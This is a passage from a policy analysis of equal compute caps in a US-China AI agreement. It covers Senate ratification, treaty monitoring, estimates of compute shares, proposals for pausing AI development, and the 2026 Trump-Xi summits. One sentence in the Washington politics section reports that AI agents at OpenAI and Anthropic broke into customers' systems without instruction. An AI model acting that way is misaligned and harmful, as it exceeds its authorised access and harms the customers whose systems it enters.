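Politicians' short horizons could also lead them to reject a cap. In the example, the American share of compute averages 58% over the six years of a Senate term, so a senator who ignores everything after that would refuse parity even while expecting China to overtake the US. Putnam describes similar short-term thinking under President Carter, who promised other leaders in 1978 that he would free American oil prices from controls. His domestic advisers postponed the full effect of this painful step until after the 1980 election.

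Carter did keep the promise, though, and many senators hope to serve more than one term. The problem also gets smaller as the lead shrinks. If the lead started at two to one, the American share without the cap would average only 42% over six years, so even a senator who considered only one term would do better with the cap.

Industry is a more constant source of opposition. Putnam expects the people whom an agreement affects most to have special influence over its ratification. The costs of a compute cap would fall heavily on a few chip designers, data centre builders and AI companies, while everyone would share its benefits. The companies could also point to the civilian uses of their products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that states want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Unlike a cap on missile silos, a low cap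 on compute could affect hospitals and banks.

Still, weapons makers also profited from the Cold War, and the Senate approved the INF Treaty and START I by large majorities. In 1972 and 1979, new weapons programmes were part of the bargain, so contractors could gain even as limits came in. Chip companies would be harder to compensate for a national cap, because the obvious compensation, buying more chips, is what the cap would limit. A cap on each training run would be easier for them to accept, since developers could still buy chips for other work.

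### Why monitoring can be dangerous

The example so far assumes that China would comply. If the senator expects cheating, C falls, and a close rival has less ground to make up in secret. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the problem is deeper than cheating, and that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order rather than stabilise it.

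Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer the best reply. With enough monitoring, each country can detect the other's cheating immediately and respond, so neither needs to trust the other or approve of its aims. In their mathematical model, if monitoring has no side effects, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

But monitoring usually has side effects. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better to exploit what it learned than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that limit allows, no deal will hold.

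Coe and Vaynman support this with several cases. Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

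Compute looks like a difficult case by their criteria. They expect monitoring to be most intrusive when the restricted item is small, quick to move or similar to civilian equipment, and most dangerous when inspectors would see other secrets at the same sites. Chips are small and mostly civilian, and a data centre could hold commercial models, customers' files and military work. But large data centres are easier to find than individual chips, so some checks might not need access to what the chips are doing.

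Coe and Vaynman also suggest that domestic opposition exists only because of this trade-off, since each country refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. The Senate's record does not fit their theory well. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty unanimously even though it had no inspections of its own, and rejected the test ban despite its monitoring network. The theory is more convincing about which treaties governments manage to negotiate than about how senators vote on them.

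### How much time a lead provides

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much monitoring a deal to pause the development of more capable AI would need. Its model shows how a smaller lead affects the risk from cheating, but it does not model a compute cap, because both countries keep adding compute during the pause.

The leader starts six months ahead. If it stops and the other country carries on in secret, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas. This diffusion slows down as the follower gets closer and there is less left to copy. In a simplified version with steady research, the catch-up time is

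T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. This is less than the original six-month gap because the leader made the same progress earlier, with less compute. The other country would have little more than a third as long to notice and respond, so Gan calculates that deterring a secret programme would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

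In the model, monitoring deters cheating by making it worse on average than complying. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme in time is enough, because a country caught cheating would be back in an open race and would lose the benefits of cooperation. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Senators who worried about tiny tests at Novaya Zemlya would probably want a higher chance of detection. By Gan's formula, a 90% chance would take six times as much monitoring, which in his example would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

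These numbers depend on many assumptions:

- **Growth.** Compute doubles every six months, and the capacity to do research doubles every year.
- **Payoffs.** Gan chose the values that each country puts on survival and control, and acknowledges that no evidence guides them.
- **Decisive leads.** Being overtaken during the pause counts as a strategic defeat. Yet in his main scenario the original leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, after the pause ended.
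- **Costs.** Monitoring costs only money and effort. The model leaves out the security risks that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The 2.7 figure is more robust than most of the others because it follows from the two catch-up times and does not depend on the payoffs. The payoffs do affect whether an agreement is worth having. For example, if two countries had equal compute and one was six months ahead, they could never sustain the pause at the standard monitoring cost, but they could at least begin it at half that cost.

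In the main scenario, growing compute cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years, even though neither country has broken the agreement. A treaty that also capped compute would prevent this if both countries complied. But an equal national cap would let China match American compute, and that situation needs the most monitoring. The pivotal senator could then have good reason to accept parity as an alternative to falling behind, but still vote no because the United States would have too little time to respond to cheating.

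A right to leave the treaty might not solve this. START I let either country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A follower with equal compute would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Even in Gan's main scenario, a six-month delay before the leader could restart would make the pause unsustainable from the first day. An AI treaty would need a faster remedy, such as a right to suspend the limits as soon as inspectors found a violation.

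## What equal limits on computing power would cost each side

In December 2026 the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the evidence suggests this lead is holding or growing. Under an equal national total, the United States would therefore give up much more than in the four-to-one example. It would give up far less under a limit on single training runs.

### The size of the lead

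Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

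The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in May 2026, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applied to 20 million, those shares give the United States 14.4 million, China 2 million and everyone else 3.6 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the American share at roughly 75%.

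China's share of the world's AI compute depends on how it is measured and whether smuggled chips are counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database and gets about 11%, because it measures the chips' electrical power rather than their speed, and China's chips tend to do less work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

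### Is the lead shrinking?

Chip production suggests the opposite. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and could be around 1% through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

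To keep a tenth of the world's compute, China needs at least a tenth of the compute the world adds. A tenth of Nvidia's output alone would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents this year. Huawei will supply 880,000, which leaves at least 1.4 million to come from smaller Chinese makers, legal imports and smuggling. That is more than twice the median estimate of all the compute smuggled through the end of 2025.

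Legal imports will probably not fill the gap soon. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than double the figure a year earlier. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Smuggling might fill more of the gap. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so this would be roughly a million H100s, or more computing power if the chips were newer. If the estimate is right, the American lead may only be holding steady.

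Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop them using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The rule treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export and gives cloud companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off restricted customers. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled, which suggests Chinese companies were renting a lot of chips.

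China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the gap between models at around seven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months. One reason models are closer is that ideas spread, as in Gan's model of a pause. Another is that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, as You points out, so a Chinese lab has to compete with the chips one American lab uses for training.

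The strongest argument that the American lead in computing power will erode depends on American policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Exports have not reached that level. By the spring Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China and was reportedly moving production to newer chips for American customers.

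China's memory industry is also growing fast. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose 613% in a year. Part of the increase came from higher prices during a worldwide shortage, and most of CXMT's business is ordinary memory rather than the kind that limits Huawei. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips in 2030, and China may have better chipmaking machines after that, but forecasts that far ahead are much less certain.

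Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031. Its other assumptions imply a US share of about 69%, which would still be more than four times China's.

The American lead in compute may therefore shrink in the future, but it is not shrinking in 2026. Suppose the lead began at seven to one and then halved every two years, as in the earlier example. The American share of the two countries' combined compute would start at 88%, fall to 50% after almost six years and average 55% over ten. Even if a senator were certain of this decline, an equal national cap would leave the United States worse off than that average, unless side payments and shared benefits made up the difference.

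### Three limits on the same forces

The table shows how three kinds of limit would affect two sides with 14.4 million and 2 million H100-equivalents. It includes the equal national total at two levels, because the level matters as much as the equality.

| Limit | United States | China | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations per training run | No cut, may grow | No cut, may grow | 7 to 1, free to change |
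| National total of 2 million | Cuts 86% | No cut, no growth | None |
| National total of 14.4 million | No cut, no growth | May grow sevenfold | 7 to 1, then shrinking |
| Freeze at existing levels | No cut, no growth | No cut, no growth | 7 to 1, fixed |

All four would satisfy a US no-inferiority rule, because none gives the United States a lower limit than China. If China applied the same rule to itself, it would exclude only the freeze.

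An equal ceiling on the size of each training run would bind only developers who want to train something larger and have the chips to do it, and most of those are American. The United States would lose the ability to get ahead with one very large training run. Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its maximum. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, could then finish the largest permitted run in about a day. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It would need about two weeks, and probably longer because Huawei's software is less mature.

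But the United States could still do far more training runs. If each country used 1% of its compute for training, the United States could complete about 45 full-size runs a year and China six. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under such a ceiling, and a country with more chips can test more ideas. It could also run more copies of the finished models.

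China might not mind the ceiling much either. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Spreading AI this way needs a lot of chips but not necessarily the largest training runs.

If both countries were limited to the same national total of 2 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to switch off 12.4 million and China none. A limit of 8.2 million, halfway between what the two countries have, would still require the United States to give up 43% of its compute and would let China quadruple its own.

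An equal total of 14.4 million would stop American growth at once and let China catch up, though neither side would have to switch anything off. Catching up would take China about 14 years at Huawei's 2026 rate, or little more than three if it could also import three million H200s a year. American chipmakers would have a strong reason to lobby for those exports, because the treaty would have closed much of their home market.

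A national total also needs a rule for assigning chips to countries. The 72% figure is based on where the chips are, but American cloud companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips that count toward other countries' totals. How many they rent isn't publicly known. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) found that if cloud providers track the number, they don't publish it. Under a limit based on location, American companies could move chips to a third country instead of switching them off, unless that country had a limit too.

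A freeze at existing levels would let the United States keep its whole lead and require China to accept a permanent limit about one-seventh as high as the American one. In 1972 the Senate accepted a launcher gap of 1.4 to 1 for only five years, and China's leaders would have little reason to accept a much larger gap for longer.

The freeze would also hold back the United States, which, unlike in 1972, is the country building faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A senator who expects the US lead to reach ten to one would see a freeze at seven to one as a concession.

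The unit of measurement would also matter. If the freeze counted chips rather than operations, each country could replace old chips with faster ones. Nvidia's best chip is rated at almost seven times the speed of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17 next year. The United States could then widen its lead without adding chips, much as it added MIRVs under the 1972 freeze on launchers.

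The limits also differ in how easily the United States could recover if the agreement collapsed. Under a per-run ceiling or a freeze, its chips would still be running. After a deep cut to an equal total, it could switch the removed chips back on only if the treaty had allowed it to store them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. Replacing 12.4 million H100-equivalents would take more than half of Nvidia's output for 2026.

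### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The strictest detailed proposal uses a per-run ceiling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

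The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The 10^24 limit is well below what developers were already using in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The limit is this low so that chips outside monitored facilities would take a long time to reach the banned level. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in a week but would need about two years to reach the banned level. A hidden group of a thousand chips would reach the banned level in 12 days.

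The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't cap either country's total computing power, so the United States could keep its 14.4 million H100-equivalents and use them to run existing models. But the draft would also ban research into better training algorithms, including the experiments in which having more chips helps. The United States would therefore lose most of the advantage it would keep if the only limit were on the computing power used in each training run. American models trained before the ban might remain the best for a while, but American companies could not extend their lead.

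Scher and colleagues list among the agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse for everyone. They also think the lead provides little safety margin, since an American pause without China might gain only about six months.

The terms are equal on paper, and both countries would sit on the executive council that governs the agreement, so a senator could not object that the American limit is lower. The agreement depends on the shared benefit, the C in the senator's calculation, being very large. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might readily give up a seven-month lead, but someone who considers that risk negligible would see no benefit that makes up for losing it.

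### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different proposal, Plan A, under which the US and China would regulate AI jointly but postpone the halt for years. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises a timeline that runs to 2040. AI would grow quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s both countries would pause at models about as capable as a human genius, use them for research on making AI safe, and later deploy millions of them.

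Plan A relies on the two governments tracking 98.5% of chips and confining them to audited data centres called "whitesites". The checks are supposed to work even if the governments don't trust each other, using technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to build up a large amount of untrackable compute.

The pause is closer to an equal ceiling on ability than on compute. In the growth years before it, the country with more chips could keep its advantage. Europe 2031 assumes, partly based on work by the AI Futures Project, that China will have a 15% share of compute in 2031. On that assumption, the United States could enter those years with more than four times China's compute. It would have to stop using that advantage for further progress only when the pause began.

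This makes Plan A initially easier for a senator to accept than the draft agreement, because the visible sacrifice comes later. But the later stage could be harder to maintain, because there would be many more chips by then, and Gan's model suggests that more compute leaves the leader less time to respond if the other country cheats.

The untracked chips also matter. Leaving 1.5% of the present world total outside the system would mean 300,000 untracked H100-equivalents, almost four times as many as Huawei has at Horinger. If the world's stock were ten times larger, the same share would be three million. A country that controlled most of these chips could run a serious secret project while both governments met the tracking target.

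### What a sceptic would count

Someone looking for an equivalent of Jackson's throw-weight in 2026 would find several candidates in Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Leader and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | Nvidia, 26 to 1 |
| Output in 2026, chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Nvidia, 4 to 1 |
| Memory speed per dollar, latest chips (GB/s) | about 0.2 | 0.2 | About even |
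| Chips linked in one high-speed system | 384 | 72 | Huawei, 5 to 1 |

Huawei links so many chips because each one is weak, so its lead on the last measure is weak evidence of its total strength. Memory is a more serious candidate. Nvidia could go from having 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 to 11 times as much in 2028, even as its advantage in speed per unit of memory grows. Memory and the links between chips also affect how well the chips can run AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for ordinary compute. A cap in H100-equivalents would miss much of that growth.

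A sceptical senator would probably choose something simpler, the compute China can actually use, including smuggled, hidden and rented chips. If both countries accepted a total of 2 million H100-equivalents and China had another 660,000 that it hadn't declared, it would have a third more than the United States despite the equal limits. This objection fits an argument by NIPP (2026), a conservative defence institute, that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding enforcement, and that shared rules on AI would therefore hurt the United States more.

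The hidden chips would matter much less if the limit applied to each training run, because the United States would keep its other 12.4 million chips. The sceptic would then have to show that China could secretly train a model above the limit, which depends on inspections rather than national totals.

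## An AI agreement with China in Washington politics

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but neither government has announced limits on compute. People in Washington have therefore argued mostly about whether to make a deal with China at all. Some of them sound like Henry Jackson, but most opponents of shared limits want to keep an American lead, which is more than the equality he asked for in 1972.

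### The aim of winning

The administration stated its aim in July 2025 in the title of its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said would not happen.

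AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump also argued winning would help with the risks. This is plausible if the danger is a hostile government with better AI than America's, but less so for accidents with American systems, which prompted much of the pressure for new rules that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents broke into customers' systems without being told to.

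On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. He added that the United States was ahead of every other country and should stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The day before, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that a moratorium or heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

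### Three summits and no written limits

After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The governments signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). By the time Xi came to Washington in September, officials had held the first of these talks (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

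Trump did not expect the September summit to go further. He said AI would be a big topic, but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and so did China (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which, like the 1963 hotline with Moscow, doesn't limit what either country can build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

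Trump sounded more flexible after the midterm elections. He told CBS in an interview broadcast on 8 November, "I don't mind guardrails," but he opposed rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In their public remarks, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

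Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The pledge applies equally to both countries and does not reduce the US lead in compute, so even a senator who wanted superiority could accept it. But neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping it.

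The two governments were still competing over chips. Washington tightened its export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the leaders left that dispute unresolved.

### The letter from 17 senators

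The clearest support in Congress for an agreement came on 23 September, the day before the main summit talks. Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI models. They called for human control of autonomous systems and technical means of checking that both countries followed the rules. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Five days earlier, a group of House Democrats had written to call for continuing talks with China on AI risks.

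The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the senators as writing about protecting "American safety and leadership in AI". They did not ask for parity. A mutual pause at current levels could preserve that leadership for a while, because the United States would keep its better models and about seven times as much compute as China. China would then have more reason to object than the Senate, unless the pause let Chinese developers catch up to the existing American models.

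Also that month, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts signed Van Hollen's letter and appeared with Schumer the same day at a news conference about the summit, as a photograph in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows.

A senator can want both an agreement and tighter chip controls without contradiction. The controls keep China behind while there is no agreement, and they give Washington something to trade in negotiating one. They would fit fairly well with a mutual pause, but would be harder to combine with an equal cap on each country's total computing power, because China would expect to be allowed to build up to its cap.

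Seventeen senators are also only a quarter of the 67 needed for a treaty, and no Republican signed.

### September's bills and the midterms

The AI bills that failed to advance in the Senate that month would have regulated American developers. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models, which the companies would control. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was too broad and could reach search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy refused. Because the Senate never voted on the bill, it is unclear how many senators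 opposed it.

A broader safety bill stalled in negotiations between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz said they did not yet agree on the text, so the committee could not take it up until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

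Republicans then lost both houses of Congress. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026) put their losses at more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats. They had held 53 Senate seats, so a net loss of seven would give Democrats and their allies 54 seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. That is six short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on a bill and 13 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty if every senator votes.

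Democrats will also choose the committee chairs. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who signed Van Hollen's letter, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and is likely to replace Cruz. She could hold hearings and advance a safety bill. But the new majority can't negotiate with Beijing, and Trump could veto any bill it passed. The election will probably affect domestic rules sooner than it affects an agreement with China.

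### The case against any deal

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their paper is better treated as a statement of their position than as independent evidence. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of the section on the state of AI, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation between the model and one of them.

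They give two reasons why China favours limits on AI. The first is that it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

They add that exposing violations isn't enough if nobody acts on them. Other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, but lacked the will to enforce it. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that arms treaties kept the United States from learning about the restricted weapons, while a country willing to cheat could keep learning about them.

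The section that Claude largely wrote argues that AI cannot be counted and capped like missiles, because the same model could draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. The proposed alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, designs and skilled workers while developing AI as fast as possible.

Their second reason is sound when applied to a low equal national total, which would require cuts only from the United States and so let China catch up. It's much weaker against a freeze at existing levels, which wouldn't help China because it would keep China far behind.

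The argument about inspection is stronger for rules on how people use AI than for limits on the number of chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips, and they admit that some get past the present controls. Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers, and a Reuters review found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

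If governments can't track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they can't track them well enough to enforce a complete blockade either. But an incomplete blockade still slows China down, whereas a treaty that China secretly broke could leave the United States worse off than it would be with no treaty.

They also cite estimates that America's control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If the lead erodes that fast, the United States has a reason to trade it for limits while it is still worth something. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that China wouldn't keep its promise, so the trade would be a bad one whenever it was made.

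### What supporters can answer

Van Hollen and his colleagues rely mainly on Cold War precedent. They wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union were also adversaries and still reached verifiable nuclear agreements. The record is more mixed than either side suggests. The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles as the INF Treaty required, but the United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019. As Coe and Vaynman argue, a deal does not need trust if each country can detect cheating in time to respond.

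Supporters have a better argument, which is that staying ahead of China gives little protection against the dangers they want to prevent. With missiles, each country mainly feared the other's weapons, but an American company could lose control of its own AI system, or criminals could use a model from either country to attack computers or design a biological weapon. Racing could make these dangers more likely. The senators also answered the charge that diplomacy would delay action at home, saying that Congress and the companies should strengthen American safeguards in the meantime.

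This argument justifies an equal compute cap only if the shared danger outweighs the lost lead and someone designs inspections that would work. The senators did not claim to have such a design, and asked the two governments to start the technical work. Their request is a good reason to hold talks, but it does not yet justify voting for a treaty.

### How much of this is Jackson's demand

| Who | Position | Main concern |
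|---|---|---|
| Trump, 29 September | No joint governance of AI with Xi | Keeping the lead |
| Trump, 8 November | No rules that leave the US in "a deep second position" | Avoiding inferiority |
| Johnson | No moratorium or heavy regulation | Winning the race |
| Schumer | Less access for China to American chips | Keeping the lead |
| Paul | No broad kill-switch requirement | Too much regulation |
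| Dodge and Hochberg | No agreement with China | Cheating, and keeping the lead |
| Van Hollen and 16 others | A formal agreement, perhaps a pause | Safety |

Trump's remark of 8 November comes closest to Jackson's no-inferiority rule. Taken literally, it is weaker, since it would allow a narrow second place. It was also about regulation rather than a treaty. Trump said that China had no such restrictions, although the 17 senators had written that China reportedly tests and registers some AI applications. Rules that bind only American companies could put the United States behind. An agreement that bound both countries equally would avoid this, so it could answer Trump's objection, and Johnson's, better than an American law could.

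Equal limits would not satisfy someone who wants the United States to stay ahead. Jackson saw equal launcher totals as an improvement because the United States was behind. Trump in September and Dodge and Hochberg in July saw the United States as ahead in AI, and they rejected shared rules partly because the rules might end that lead. Their position is closer to that of Jacob Javits, who in 1972 wanted to keep the option of superiority.

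Paul worried about what a vague federal requirement would do to doctors and search engines. His objection did not depend on China, so neither a higher American limit nor better inspections in China would answer it.

### Which measure could be capped

Two AI companies have recently disagreed about what a limit should measure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

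Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

The proposal was for companies, not governments, but a treaty limiting the ability of AI models would have the same problem. That ability, like a missile's accuracy in 1972, is hard to check from outside. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what the chips are doing, but to measure perplexity they would need to test the models, including any that a government kept secret.

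According to Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An equal ceiling of 10^26 per training run would have blocked few of them. Such a ceiling should be easy for the Senate to accept because it would restrict American companies little at first, but it would also do little to slow AI down. To remain effective as methods improved, the ceiling would have to come down over time, and both countries would have to agree to each reduction.

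### What voters think

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, reported by KSL, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

These questions don't measure support for an agreement with China. Some of the 55% might change their minds if only American companies slowed down, and some of the others might support a slowdown that also bound China. Smetana and colleagues found very broad support for arms control talks with Russia and China, but talks are easier to support than a particular limit. Pollsters could learn more by telling people that the United States has about seven times China's compute and asking whether they would accept the same ceiling for both countries. Without such a question, neither side can say whether voters favour or reject parity.

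### Which route an agreement would take

The pledges Trump has made so far don't need a vote in Congress. A binding compute cap probably would need one, though it isn't clear that the 1961 statute on arms agreements would require it. The statute covers limits on American armed forces or "armaments" and doesn't mention computing power. In ordinary English, a chip that runs a chatbot isn't an armament. The Commerce Department also controls AI chips as goods with both civilian and military uses, which American export law separates from weapons.

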